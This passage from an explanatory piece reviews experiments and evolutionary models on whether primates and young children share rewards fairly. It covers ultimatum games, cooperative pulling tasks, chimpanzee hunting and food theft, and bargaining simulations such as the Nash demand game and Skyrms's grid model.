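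Carelessness or confusion is a more plausible explanation because of how Proctor and colleagues selected their animals. A chimpanzee could take part only after choosing the 5/1 token in at least 18 of 24 training trials with a passive partner. Every proposer therefore started with a strong preference for 5/1, so later carelessness or confusion could only move its choices towards the equal token. But confusion can't easily explain why SH chose the equal token 92% of the time.

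If the responders did influence the proposers, they may have done so by intimidation. RT spat water at MS three times, and twice hit the mesh between them as MS was about to pass a token. Proctor and colleagues found no significant link between threats and offers, but threats were too rare for a good test. A proposer that gives more to a partner who spits at her may only want to be left alone, rather than to divide the food equally.

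Twenty children aged two to seven played the same token game, and none of them rejected an offer either. Some complained, saying things like "you got more than me", but still handed over the token. Proctor and colleagues used the children's results to show that the two species behave alike. But children do reject unequal divisions in other experiments, so their acceptances here suggest that this version of the game doesn't bring out rejections in anyone. If so, the chimpanzees' acceptances are weak evidence that they don't care about fairness, and the experiment supports neither side on how responders feel.

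Henrich and Silk also questioned the human standard in the comparison. In the smallest-scale societies, people often make low offers and rarely reject them, and equal offers are more common where people depend more on markets. Brosnan and de Waal had argued in their 2004 reply that even the lowest average offer in one cross-cultural study, 26% by the Machiguenga of Peru, was too high for completely selfish people with no idea of fairness, but a selfish proposer who feared rejection might also offer that much.

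Bueno-Guerra and colleagues compared chimpanzees' offers in the ultimatum game with those in the dictator game, in which the recipient has to take whatever the proposer gives. The chimpanzees were no more generous in the ultimatum game, even though fear of rejection should make proposers offer more, and their generosity declined over the sessions. They did give a partner more food when doing so didn't reduce their own share, which suggests some goodwill but not a strategy for avoiding rejection.

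### Refusing when there is something better

In *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game*, Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano (2021) gave some responders another way to get food. Both species used this alternative to reject unequal offers, and proposers tended to offer more to responders who had it. This is the clearest sign so far that apes can use refusal in this kind of game, which makes it harder to attribute all the earlier acceptances to a failure to understand refusal.

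Rejecting an unequal offer is weaker evidence that apes dislike inequality if the alternative is worth more than the offer, because a responder who cares only about food will also reject the offer. To show inequity aversion, an ape would have to turn down an unequal offer for an alternative that gave it less food.

Competition between proposers can also raise offers. In *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun, 2024), two chimpanzees made offers to a third, who could accept only one offer. The proposers increased their offers over the trials, as sellers cut prices when competing for a customer. A responder can therefore end up with a larger share even if none of the chimpanzees cares about equality.

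Bueno-Guerra and colleagues suggest that the apes may accept low offers because they have no shared understanding of how to divide a windfall. Chimpanzees seldom offer each other food, so any offer may pleasantly surprise the responder. They argue that primates might object more to an unequal division when the food is earned by work and the partners have done different amounts of work.

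## How do primates divide a reward they earned together?

Capuchins that trade stones for food earn their rewards separately. Studies in which animals have to work together for food and then divide it come closer to the usual moral claim. Helping makes an animal more likely to get a share among capuchins in one experiment and among some wild chimpanzees that hunt in groups, but there is much less evidence that it gets an equal share.

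### What working together adds

If two fishermen haul in a net that neither could lift alone and one keeps nearly all the catch, he is keeping something the other helped to produce. That gives the other a claim against him that a worse-paid gardener does not have against her neighbour.

A fisherman can have a claim to some of the catch without having a claim to half. Equal shares seem fair if both fishermen pulled equally hard, since neither can give a reason for getting more. If one did most of the pulling, he might deserve most of the fish by the same reasoning, and a third man who watched from the beach would deserve none. So animals could reward helpers without dividing food equally.

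Sharing with helpers also has a practical benefit. "Without joint payoffs, there would be no joint hunting," according to de Waal's *How Animals Do Business* (2005). A hunter that never gets any meat would do better to look for food alone. Sharing could persist because it keeps helpers coming back, even if no animal thinks a helper is owed anything.

### Capuchins that pull together

Olson (2000) explains in *De Waal study shows monkeys share food* that wild capuchins hunt as a group, although only one of them catches the prey. De Waal and Berger (2000) modelled an experiment on this. Two capuchins had to pull together to bring in a tray, but only one would get the food, and both could see beforehand which one. The other monkey still helped, and the one that got the food then shared more with its neighbour than it did after pulling in a tray alone.

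De Waal and Berger suggested several possible reasons why owners shared more with partners that had helped them. The owner might keep a mental score of services or feel something like gratitude. More simply, working closely with a partner might put the owner in a friendlier mood, so that it tolerates the partner taking some food. In that case, the owner doesn't need to judge that the helper has earned anything. The experiment shows that help increased sharing, but not that the monkeys aimed at equal shares.

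Capuchins' willingness to help depends on what they get. Cronin (2008) describes another experiment in which pairs pulled in a weighted tray less successfully when it held food for only one of them. Cotton-top tamarins, a much smaller South American monkey, kept cooperating in Cronin's own experiments even when they got nothing. A species can therefore be very cooperative even if its members don't need a fair return to help.

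In de Waal and Berger's experiment, the researchers decided which monkey got the food. Brosnan, Freeman and de Waal (2006), in *Partner's Behavior, Not Reward Distribution, Determines Success in an Unequal Cooperative Task*, left this partly to the monkeys. According to the Emory Report, the university's newspaper, two capuchins had to pull a bar that was too heavy for one, which brought in a tray with two cups of food. Sometimes both cups held the same food, and sometimes one held a grape and the other apple.

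The monkeys' success depended on how the partners behaved when the rewards were unequal. Pairs that tended to take turns getting the grape obtained food more than twice as often as pairs in which one monkey usually took it. Brosnan was surprised that unequal rewards did not in themselves make the monkeys less successful.

The pairs that took turns came close to dividing the grapes equally, since each monkey got about half of them in the long run. A monkey that stopped pulling also denied its partner the grape, whereas a monkey that refuses cucumber in the token exchange task doesn't change what its partner gets. But envy of the grape can't fully explain why cooperation broke down, because pairs with a greedy partner also cooperated poorly when both cups held the same food.

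The experimenters didn't assign pairs to take turns, either. Two monkeys that get on well may be more willing both to take turns and pull together, while a timid monkey may keep away from the bar because it fears its partner. The result makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that monopolising the best food ruins cooperation.

Capuchins can also tolerate unequal rewards. In *Anything for a cheerio* (2021), Robinson and colleagues had them play an assurance game, in which both players do best if both choose the cooperative option, but a player that chooses it alone does badly. The capuchins kept coordinating even when cooperation gave one monkey a larger reward than the other. We would expect this from animals that care mainly about their own food, because even the monkey that got less did better by cooperating.

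### Children and chimpanzees

*Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees* (Hamann, Warneken and colleagues, 2011) reports the experiments that best separate joint work from parallel work. Pairs of young children did a task that left one child with three marbles and the other with one. The child with three could even out the split by handing one over.

In the first experiment, pairs of two- and three-year-olds pulled on both ends of a rope to bring in a board with two marbles at each end. As the board moved, one marble rolled to the other side, leaving one child with three marbles and the other with one. In the comparison condition, the board was already within reach when the children came in, with three marbles at one end and one at the other. Children with three marbles gave one up more often when the pair had worked for them.

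The second experiment started with all four marbles in a bunch, which ruled out the possibility that the lucky child was only returning a marble that had started on its partner's side. It also added a condition in which each child pulled in a separate board with its own rope, the children's equivalent of separate rewards for parallel work. Three-year-olds shared more after joint work than after working side by side or doing nothing, while two-year-olds shared about equally often in all three conditions.

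The children might also have shared so that their partner would pull again. In the third experiment, the researchers therefore gave three-year-olds a single turn and used only the results of children who understood that it was the last. After joint work, nine of 12 lucky children (75%) evened out the marbles, compared with three of 12 (25%) after parallel work (p = 0.039).

In the parallel condition, the lucky child had worked beside a partner who got less, much like the capuchin that trades for grapes, and usually kept the extra marble. Even in humans, then, three-year-olds apparently treat parallel pay differently from a shared payoff, which is a problem for using reactions to the first as evidence about the second.

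Warneken, Lohse and colleagues (2011), in *Young Children Share the Spoils After Collaboration*, likewise found that three-year-olds mostly shared equally after working together. But in Hamann's experiments both children contributed equally, so equal shares and shares in proportion to work would have been the same. The children were also all German. Hamann told Bower (2011), in *Kids share, chimps stash*, that researchers needed to test three-year-olds in other cultures, especially in foraging groups. The anthropologist Kim Hill pointed out in the same article that foragers often exchange different goods, such as berries for firewood, instead of working together on one task.

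Hamann and colleagues built a similar apparatus for 12 chimpanzees, each of which worked with two different partners. The chimpanzees sat in adjacent rooms and pulled on opposite ends of a rope to bring in four grapes, two for each animal. On the way, one of the unlucky animal's grapes fell onto a see-saw below. The see-saw's tilt decided which animal got it, and the researchers ran three versions that made sharing increasingly easy for the lucky animal.

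| Who could tip the see-saw | What happened to the fallen grape |
|---|---|
| Either chimpanzee | The partner took it in 63% of trials, and the lucky chimpanzee took it in the rest |
| Only the lucky chimpanzee | The lucky chimpanzee took it in 98% of trials |
| Only the lucky chimpanzee, which could not get the grape itself | The lucky chimpanzee gave it to the partner in 17% of trials |

In the first version, the chimpanzees often ended up with two grapes each, but mainly because the partner was quick. The lucky chimpanzee never tipped the grape towards its partner, and willingly let the partner take it in only 4% of trials. Whether the pair had worked for the grapes or found them already in place made no significant difference in any of the three versions.

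De Waal told Bower that the rope task might have confused the chimpanzees. Hamann replied that they understood the device thoroughly. In training, the chimpanzees often tipped food into the other room when they could go through a door and eat it there, which supports Hamann's reply. Another possible objection is that the children were dividing toys while the chimpanzees were dividing food. Hamann answered in National Geographic's *Children share when they work together, chimps do not* that other work had found no difference in how children share food and toys.

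A bigger problem is that the chimpanzees shared so rarely that joint work had little chance to affect sharing. Handing food over accounts for only about 1–4% of food sharing among chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans, according to *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*. They mostly share by letting others take some, and only the first version of the apparatus allowed this.

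The second version could not have produced a significant result, because only four chimpanzees shared at different rates in the two conditions, and with four animals the lowest possible p-value is 0.125. The chimpanzees didn't behave like the three-year-olds, but these experiments can't rule out a small effect of working together.

### Sharing in the same room

Two later experiments let chimpanzees share in their usual way. Melis, Schneider and Tomasello (2011), in *Chimpanzees, Pan troglodytes, share food in the same way*, tested pairs with food that was easy to divide and with a single large piece of fruit. Animals that were closer to the food when it arrived got more of it, and dominant animals got more of the large fruit. Whether the pair had worked together to get the food made no difference to how they shared it.

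A chimpanzee with food can favour a helper over a bystander only if both are present. In *How chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) share the spoils with collaborators and bystanders*, John, Duguid and colleagues (2019) therefore tested 13 chimpanzees in groups of three at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. Half a watermelon or papaya lay on a platform outside the enclosure. In some trials one animal could pull it in alone, and in others two had to pull while the third stood by.

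The chimpanzee that reached the fruit first spent about 83% of the trial eating, whether or not it had needed help. Helpers ate for no longer than bystanders. The best predictor of eating time was again how close an animal had been to the fruit when the fruit came within reach.

Helpers begged more than bystanders (p = 0.03), and John and colleagues suggest that they may have expected more. If so, the owner did not honour that expectation. But some chimpanzees may like fruit more than others do, which would make them more likely both to help and to beg. When the researchers compared how much the same individuals begged as helpers and as bystanders to a solo puller, they found no clear difference, although they warn that this analysis was not very stable.

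Chimpanzees keep track of some kinds of help. John and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Schmelz and others in which a chimpanzee could deliver food to itself alone or to itself and a partner. It was more likely to feed both if the partner had made the choice possible by unlocking a door, especially if the partner had given up food to do so. The chimpanzee was not already holding the food when it chose, which may make generosity easier.

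### Who gets the meat after a hunt?

Wild chimpanzees hunt monkeys in groups, and the animal that makes the catch keeps the largest portion. In 1994 Christophe Boesch reported that hunters in the Taï forest in Ivory Coast got more meat than bystanders, and argued that the meat's owners were rewarding them for taking part. At Gombe in Tanzania, Ian Gilby found that begging mattered most in whether owners shared. A beggar that grabs at the meat slows down the owner's eating, so the owner may do better to give some away and be left alone.

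Samuni, Preis and colleagues (2018) returned to Taï to test these explanations against each other in *Reward of labor coordination and hunting success in wild chimpanzees*. They watched 143 hunts by two groups of chimpanzees. Lone hunters succeeded 16% of the time and hunting parties 61%, so the meat usually depended partly on joint effort.

For 53 successful hunts, the researchers knew who had hunted, who had begged and who had eaten. Among adults that begged, not counting the animal that made the catch, 97% of the hunters got meat, compared with 70% of those that had not hunted. Rank made no clear difference, though older animals were more likely to get a share. Hunters didn't beg for longer than bystanders or harass the owner more often, so Gilby's explanation doesn't account for their advantage.

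Hunters also did not seem to benefit from being closer to the meat, although closeness to the food had decided who ate in the captive experiments. Samuni and colleagues point out that hunters often end up scattered through different trees, while bystanders follow on the ground and can reach the meat sooner. However, John and colleagues note that the analysis did not include distance.

It did not include friendship either, so if friends tend to hunt together, owners might be favouring their friends and not their fellow hunters. The same team's second study of food sharing at Taï covered meat, honey and large fruits. According to the Max Planck Society's *Wild chimpanzees share food with friends*, owners favoured their friends, and neither high rank nor harassment influenced them.

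Among these explanations, contribution has the best support at Taï, though friendship is a serious rival, and the answer may differ elsewhere. *Chimpanzees Share Forbidden Fruit* (Hockings, Humle and colleagues, 2007) cites long-term data from Mahale, in Tanzania, suggesting that alpha males use meat to maintain coalitions and never share it with potential rivals. Rank matters there because the owner wants support from others, not because rank entitles anyone to meat.

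Boesch (2012) offers one explanation for the difference between Taï and the captive experiments: captivity is so safe and undemanding that primates there develop less sophisticated social abilities. But the chimpanzees in John's experiment spent their days in a large forest and already knew how to work together, so captivity does not obviously explain why they ignored who had helped. Fruit may also be a poor substitute for meat, which takes longer to eat and so gives others more time to beg.

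Even the evidence from Taï covers only which chimpanzees got meat, not how much each got, so a hunter that received a scrap counted the same as one that received a leg. Most bystanders that begged also got meat. The chimpanzees may well reward participation, but these data don't show that they divide meat equally or in proportion to each hunter's effort.

### Friends, tolerance and theft

Animals must tolerate each other near food to share it. Bonobos are generally more tolerant in pairs than chimpanzees, and *Bonobos voluntarily hand food to others* (Krupenye et al., 2018) reports that bonobos also do better at cooperative tasks in which one animal could take all the food. Tolerance can keep cooperation going even if the animals follow no rule about how much each should get.

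A 2026 experiment gave chimpanzees a shared supply of yoghurt that stayed accessible only if at least one of them left its stick in place and waited to eat. The Max Planck Society's *Chimpanzees are better at solving resource dilemmas in larger, more tolerant groups* reports that pairs usually removed all the sticks quickly and lost access. Groups of four did better, although the researchers had expected the opposite from research on people. Someone had to accept a temporary disadvantage to keep the yoghurt available, so a chimpanzee that insisted on eating whenever the others did would have made everyone worse off.

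Oded Ritov, who led the meta-analysis of inequity aversion, and colleagues tested whether friendship also restrains chimpanzees from taking food, working with 26 chimpanzees on Ngamba Island. *Chimpanzees steal less pineapple from their friends* (Bassi, 2026) reports that the researchers first watched the animals for more than 800 hours and identified friends by grooming and time spent close together. In the experiment, one chimpanzee sat in a room with three pieces of pineapple on a tray, and another in a second room could pull a rope to take the tray away.

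The chimpanzees stole from friends in 61% of trials and from others in 70%. The researchers tested the same animals with a friend and with a non-friend, so a few habitual thieves could not by themselves create the difference. Primatology.net's *Chimpanzees Stole Pineapple 61% of the Time From Friends, 70% From Strangers* (2026) gives the result as statistically significant (p = 0.006) across 138 trials. (Despite the headline, the others were not strangers.)

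The effect is still small. If half of the 138 trials were with friends, the chimpanzees stole about 42 times from friends and 48 times from others. A difference of six thefts would not be significant in a simple comparison that treated every trial as independent, so the result depends on the more sensitive comparison of each animal's behavior with friends and with others. Most of the chimpanzees' restraint had nothing to do with friendship, since they always pulled the tray in practice trials when nobody was eating from it, but left it alone in 30% of trials when the animal eating was not a friend.

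Fear of retaliation might explain some of that restraint, but it doesn't easily explain why the chimpanzees stole less from friends, who would presumably be less dangerous to rob. According to Bassi, victims were more upset at first when the thief was a friend, judging by their stomping, pounding and screeching, but they calmed down faster. Thieves that had stolen from a non-friend showed negative emotions for longer.

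Agencia SINC's *Los chimpancés roban menos comida a sus amigos que al resto* reports the researchers' interpretation that chimpanzees seem to expect special treatment from their closest companions. A victim with this expectation would be more upset when a friend steals than when another chimpanzee does. In *Fairness expectations scaffolded the evolution of larger groups*, Ritov, Jacobs and Engelmann (2025) propose that such expectations, based on relationships, developed into expectations of fairness during human evolution, and that these helped the societies of early humans and their extinct relatives to grow and hold together.

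An expectation about friends is very different from a general rule of equal shares. Suppose a chimpanzee catches a monkey with equal help from a friend and another hunter. Under a rule of equal shares, the two helpers have the same claim to the meat. If chimpanzees' expectations depend on relationships, the friend can expect more, and the other hunter has less reason to be disappointed with a small piece. The theft experiment also began with all the food in front of one animal, and neither animal had earned it. It therefore tested whether a friend would leave the food alone, not how the two would divide a reward they had earned together.

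The three-year-olds in Hamann's study came closer to following a general rule. Each child's partner was from the same kindergarten in every condition, but the children shared much more after working together.

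## Why would evolution favour equal shares?

An animal that turns down food because a neighbour has more, or lets a partner take half of what it could have kept, is worse off for the moment. If evolution favoured such behaviour, it must have brought some other benefit. Most explanations start from the fact that partners can leave. A hunter that keeps getting scraps can hunt with someone else, so one that hands out scraps may end up hunting alone. In some models of this process, equal division nearly always takes over, while in others greedy and modest individuals continue to coexist.

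### The cooperation hypothesis

Brosnan and de Waal proposed in 2014 that sensitivity to unequal rewards evolved together with cooperation between animals that are neither relatives nor mates. An animal that notices it is getting less than its partner can protest, which may win it a larger share, or look for a better partner. A capuchin's refusal of cucumber would then be a reaction that usually benefits the animal in the wild, although it achieves nothing in a test compartment.

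Brosnan and de Waal call this aversion to getting less "first-order inequity aversion", and the aversion to getting more "second-order inequity aversion". The second-order kind would have evolved later, since giving up food now to keep a partner takes foresight and self-control. They thought only humans had developed this into a complete sense of fairness, and the signs of it in chimpanzees are weak.

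The hypothesis predicts that species will react to unequal rewards if they often cooperate outside the family and can easily change partners. In 2014 the results seemed to fit. Researchers had reported reactions in chimpanzees, capuchins, macaques, dogs and crows, but none in orangutans or squirrel monkeys, which cooperate less with non-relatives. Marmosets, tamarins and owl monkeys did not react either. They depend on a mate or family to raise their young, so they would lose a great deal by leaving a partner.

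Some later results also fit a link between cooperation and aversion to inequity. Brosnan and colleagues reported in 2021 that western lowland gorillas showed no aversion to inequity in a token exchange task. In 2022 they tested female squirrel monkeys in groups and concluded that the monkeys' responses supported the link.

But researchers already knew most of the 2014 results when they formed the hypothesis, so those results can't test it. A better test would be a prediction about an untested species, such as Brosnan and de Waal's suggestion that cats, which hunt alone, should care less about unequal rewards than dogs do. More seriously, the pattern itself may not be real, since the meta-analysis found no reaction to a neighbour's reward beyond disappointment.

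The token exchange task also fits the hypothesis poorly, because the experimenter sets the rewards and a capuchin would gain nothing by switching to a different neighbour. If animals evolved to abandon partners who treat them badly, we would expect them to protest at the experimenter with or without a neighbour present, which is what Engelmann and colleagues found in chimpanzees. The hypothesis could therefore be right about why animals resent poor treatment even if they never compare themselves with a neighbour.

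Brosnan and de Waal think that animals need to compare their own share with a partner's, because natural selection favours those that do better than their competitors, not those that merely do well. But a partner is only one competitor among many. Suppose a monkey gets three pieces of food from a joint effort and its partner keeps seven. It should stay with that partner if others would give it two pieces and leave if they would give it four. The partner's share matters mainly as a clue to what the monkey could get elsewhere.

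### When partners can leave

In *A mutualistic approach to morality*, Baumard, André and Sperber (2013) use similar reasoning to argue that human morality is an adaptation to an environment in which individuals competed to be chosen as partners. Anyone who offered less than others was left out of cooperation and anyone who offered more was exploited, so the best strategy was to share costs and benefits impartially. *Free to choose* contrasts this with older theories in which an individual tries to change a bad partner's behaviour, for example by refusing to help until the partner helps. Under partner choice, the individual can find another partner instead.

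Debove, Baumard and André (2017), in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, tested the idea by simulating 500 individuals on a computer. Each was randomly assigned at birth to produce either one or two units of food when it cooperated. Whenever two unattached individuals met, the computer picked one at random to set the division. The other knew in advance what it would get, and could accept or go back to looking for a partner. Individuals that gathered more food had more offspring, which inherited their parent's offers and demands with occasional mutations. At the start, everyone offered nothing and accepted anything.

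The outcome depended on how much an individual lost by leaving its partner. If new partners were easy to find and partnerships lasted a long time, choosy individuals did better, and offers rose over the generations. Two equally productive individuals came to divide their food equally. When a less productive individual divided the food with a more productive one, it gave away about two-thirds, and when the more productive one made the division, it gave away about one-third. Each therefore received what it had contributed, and equal shares evolved only between individuals that contributed equally.

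These shares follow from each individual's opportunity cost, which is what it could get elsewhere. Two highly productive individuals make four units together. Either could set the next division, so each can expect two units on average. By the same reasoning, a less productive individual can expect one unit from a partner like itself. When the two types meet, they produce three units.

- If the less productive individual offers an equal split of 1.5 units each, its partner does better to leave and wait for two.
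- If it offers 2.5 units, it keeps only 0.5 and would have done better with a partner of its own type.
- If it offers two units and keeps one, neither has a reason to leave.

When new partners were hard to find, offers stayed low and whoever set the division kept most of the food, even if they had contributed only a third of it. Their advantage came from setting the terms for a partner who had no better option.

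Debove and colleagues got the same result when they let productivity vary continuously and replaced the fixed offers and demands with small neural networks. They acknowledge that their simulated individuals always know each other's reputations, and that real populations are divided into families and camps, which might limit the choice of partners. A monkey may have to learn how stingy a partner is by working with it, whereas people can ask around.

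Some evidence suggests that people choose partners in the way these models require. Raihani and Barclay (2016), in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, had people choose between partners who differed in wealth and in how fairly they shared. If two partners were equally fair, people usually chose the richer one. But they preferred a poor partner who shared fairly to a rich one who was stingy, especially when wealth was likely to change. This makes sense even for someone who cares only about money, because a partner's wealth may disappear while the habit of sharing remains.

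The evidence from apes is more indirect. Brosnan and de Waal describe an experiment in which pairs of chimpanzees could cooperate for either an equal split, with five pieces of food each, or an unequal one, with ten pieces for one animal and one for the other. Dominant animals preferred the chance of ten, but the pairs worked for the equal split almost half the time. A subordinate that can refuse to cooperate has some bargaining power, as responders did in the ultimatum game when they had another way to get food.

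In *Bargaining power and the evolution of un-fair, non-mutualistic moral norms*, Guala (2013) objects that Baumard and colleagues' theory explains small foraging societies and large modern democracies, which are both fairly egalitarian, but not the much less equal societies that came between them. Guala thinks bargaining power explains all three, and that fair sharing is a special case.

Debove's simulations can partly account for this, because they also produce very unequal divisions when leaving a partner is hard. A serf who cannot leave the lord's land is much like a simulated individual who can't find another partner. But if bargaining power explains both the equal and the unequal societies, evolution has given people a tendency to settle for the terms they can get, which will be equal only in some circumstances. Guala therefore expects social norms to vary more and be easier to change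 than Baumard and colleagues suggest.

### Dividing a cake

In Debove's simulations, one individual proposes a division and the other accepts or leaves. Other models have both sides make demands at the same time. In *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?*, O'Connor credits the mathematician John Nash with introducing this game in 1950. Two players each demand part of a resource, such as a cake. If the demands add up to no more than the whole, both get what they asked for. Otherwise they get little or, in the simplest version, nothing.

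Self-interest alone does not determine what the players should demand. If Jack is sure that Jill will demand 10%, his best reply is 90%, and if Jill is sure that Jack will demand 90%, her best reply is 10%. The same holds for any two demands that add up to 100%. But *Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms, 1999) reports that people who play this game in experiments always divide equally. The philosopher Brian Skyrms has tried to explain why with evolutionary models.

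D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, describe a simple version that Skyrms used, in which players can demand only 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 of the cake. The table shows what a player gets.

| Player's demand | Other player demands 1/3 | Other player demands 1/2 | Other player demands 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
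| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Players meet at random, and demands that earn more than average become more common in the next generation. This can happen because successful players have more offspring or because others copy them.

If everyone demands 1/2, everyone gets 1/2. A newcomer who demands 1/3 gets only 1/3, and one who demands 2/3 gets nothing, so neither can spread. Demanding 1/2 is the only single demand that can resist every newcomer, which makes it the game's only evolutionarily stable strategy.

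But a mixture of demands can be stable too. Suppose half the population is modest and demands 1/3, and the other half is greedy and demands 2/3.

- A modest player always gets 1/3.
- A greedy player gets 2/3 from modest players, whom it meets half the time, and nothing from other greedy players. Its average is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.
- A newcomer who demands 1/2 gets it from modest players, whom it also meets half the time, and nothing from greedy ones. Its average is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

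The newcomer does worse than everyone else, so fair demands die out. The mixture is also stable: if greedy players increased to 60% of the population, they would average only 0.4 × 2/3, or about 0.27, and their numbers would fall again. Yet everyone is worse off than in a population where all demand 1/2, because on average a third of the cake is wasted. This happens because greedy players get nothing when they meet each other, and pairs of modest players leave part of the cake unclaimed.

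The population's starting mix of demands determines which of the two outcomes it reaches. If half the players demand 1/3, a sixth demand 1/2 and a third demand 2/3, all three demands earn 1/3 on average. A small disturbance to this balance sends the population either to equal division or to the mixture of greedy and modest players.

Alexander and Skyrms also had players divide ten dimes, which allows more possible demands. In 100,000 runs from random starting points, the population reached equal division 62% of the time. In another 27%, it ended with some players demanding four dimes and others demanding six. Most of the rest ended with demands of three and seven. Evolution in this model favours equal division, but more than a third of the runs ended in unequal division.

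Occasional mistakes or experiments could eventually move a population from a mixture of demands to equal division. The economist Peyton Young showed that, in the very long run, a population will spend nearly all its time dividing equally if experiments are rare enough. Alexander and Skyrms doubt that this explains much, because the wait could be extremely long. In a population of 10,000 split between demands of four and six, 1,334 of the players demanding six would have to try five at once.

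### Meeting one's own kind

In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), Skyrms suggested that players are somewhat more likely to meet others who make the same demand. This helps fair players most, because they do well against each other, while greedy players get nothing when they meet each other.

Skyrms set a player's chance of meeting someone who makes the same demand at p + e(1 − p), where p is the frequency of that demand and e measures how strongly like meets like. With e at 0.2, greedy players meet each other more often than under random pairing, so the mixture settles at 62.5% modest and 37.5% greedy, and both still average 1/3. A few fair players added to this mixture meet one another 20% of the time and modest players 50% of the time. They average 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.35, slightly more than everyone else, so fair demands spread. By the same arithmetic, fair demands can spread whenever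 e is above 1/6.

D'Arms and colleagues asked why players should tend to meet others who make the same demands. Relatives might live near each other and make similar demands, but Skyrms wanted the explanation to cover learning and deliberate choice as well as genes. A greedy player with any choice would avoid other greedy players, and a modest player has no reason to care whom it meets. In simulations where only the fair players sought each other out, a mixture of greedy and modest players again became a possible outcome. When greedy players also avoided each other, the range of starting points that led to this mixture grew by about 67%, and it grew by another 13% when being choosy carried a penalty.

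### Bargaining with neighbours

The model that Alexander and Skyrms published a year later offers one answer, because players who make the same demand come to meet each other without anyone having to assume that they do. They placed 10,000 players on a 100-by-100 grid. In each generation, every player divided ten dimes with each of its eight neighbours, then copied the demand of its most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better. Because players copied their neighbours, clusters with the same demand soon formed.

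Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after about 16 generations on average. It failed only when fewer than 17 of the 10,000 players started out demanding five dimes. In one test, Alexander and Skyrms started with no players demanding five, and the population settled into demands of four and six. When they then let players try other demands at random, any small clump of players demanding five grew until it covered the grid.

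Fair sharing spreads because fair players at the edge of a clump get more than the greedy players next to them. A player well inside the clump gets five dimes from each of eight neighbours, or 40 in all. A greedy player just outside the edge gets nothing from the three fair players it faces. Even if its other five neighbours are all modest, it gets only six dimes from each, or 30. The fair players facing it get five dimes from each of seven neighbours, or 35, so nobody has a reason to copy the greedy player, and players outside the clump start copying the fair ones.

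A player who demands nine can do better for a while. With five neighbours who demand one, it gets 45, more than anyone else, so its neighbours copy it. But then these players demand nine from each other and get nothing, and within a generation or two the fair players have taken back the places they lost.

Alexander and Skyrms checked whether the result came from having fixed neighbours or from the way players copied each other. They ran each combination 10,000 times.

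| Whom players bargain with and copy | Whom they copy | Runs ending in equal division |
|---|---|---|
| The same neighbours every time | The most successful | 9,972 |
| The same neighbours every time | Anyone more successful, in proportion to success | 9,973 |
| New random players every time | The most successful | 6,833 |
| New random players every time | Anyone more successful, in proportion to success | 6,964 |

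Having players bargain with fixed neighbours made a large difference, while the way they copied one another made almost none. Alexander and Skyrms called both kinds of bargaining artificial abstractions, but thought bargaining with neighbours might be closer to the early stages of human cultural evolution.

This model and Debove's reach equal division from nearly opposite assumptions. Players on the grid can never leave their neighbours, whereas Debove's individuals divide equally only if they lose little by leaving. Both models can be right, because one side sets the terms in Debove's simulations and neither does on the grid. But to explain equal sharing in early humans or chimpanzees, someone would have to show which situation they were in.

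The copying rule is also open to question. D'Arms and colleagues had pointed out that a rational player surrounded by modest people would demand 2/3 instead of copying them. They also doubted that people in the past often faced a game like this, with a windfall to divide and a referee who takes it away if the demands are too high. The closest natural equivalents might be food that spoils during an argument or a fight that does more harm than the food is worth. If so, the model should apply to other social hunters too. Drawing on a brief literature search and nature documentaries they had seen, they found that lions, at least, usually seem to divide their prey unequally.

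The players on the grid are also interchangeable. If some were visibly tall and others short, a custom could arise in which tall players demand 2/3 from short ones, who demand 1/3. These demands add up to the whole, so nothing is wasted, and a short player who asked a tall one for half would get nothing. In *Power by Association*, LaCroix and O'Connor use models of this kind to study unequal conventions between recognisable groups, such as genders or races, and how people who are not themselves powerless can still end up disadvantaged because of their group. Equal division is much easier to explain when players differ only in their demands.

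### Levelling in animal groups

Real animal groups are rarely so uniform. Some members are stronger or higher in rank, but weaker members have ways to limit what the dominant ones can take. In 2026 Danai Papageorgiou, Monique Borgerhoff Mulder, Sarah Brosnan and Eli Strauss brought many examples together under the name levelling. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm had used the term in the 1990s for how hunter-gatherers restrain would-be leaders through ridicule, disobedience, expulsion and sometimes execution.

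Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *How Animals Reduce Inequality Within Groups* (2026) gives examples from other species. Dwarf mongooses withhold grooming and support. Spotted hyenas, chimpanzees and mandrills form coalitions against dominant animals. When dominant male vulturine guineafowl, large ground birds, keep a patch of food to themselves, the excluded birds may start to walk away, and the males then follow the group.

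The guineafowl show how being able to leave can give weaker animals some power. The excluded birds weren't getting any food, so they lose nothing by walking off, while a dominant male that stayed behind would lose the group. This is close to what partner choice models predict, although here a whole group moves rather than one animal changing partners.

But the birds that leave get none of the food. They reduce the difference between themselves and the male by making him give up the patch. A coalition that overthrows a dominant chimpanzee may likewise want his position, not a more equal group. Papageorgiou and colleagues' theoretical paper treats levelling as something that happens when the gains outweigh the losses. That can explain why inequality in a group has limits, even if no animal has an idea of how much is too much.

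### From behaviour to motives

These models show how equal division could spread and persist among individuals who started out selfish, and why it might fail when some of them cannot leave or when one group can dictate terms to another. They explain much less about what goes on in the mind of someone who shares. Baumard and colleagues distinguish why morality evolved from how it works psychologically. A player on Alexander and Skyrms's grid demands five dimes because a neighbour did well that way. It has no view about what others deserve and no reaction when one neighbour takes nine dimes from another. D'Arms and colleagues had substantial doubts that a tendency to demand half has much to do with a concept of justice.

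Someone might share equally out of fear that a partner will leave, out of habit, out of affection, or in the belief that the partner is owed half. Debove and colleagues think natural selection has given people a genuine preference for the fair shares that bargaining would produce, so people don't have to calculate them. That is plausible, but the simulations would give the same results if every individual were calculating or, as Debove and colleagues accept, if people had learned fair sharing from their culture instead of inheriting it. They don't count the experiments on monkeys and apes as evidence for an evolved sense of fairness either, because simpler explanations of the animals' reactions remain.

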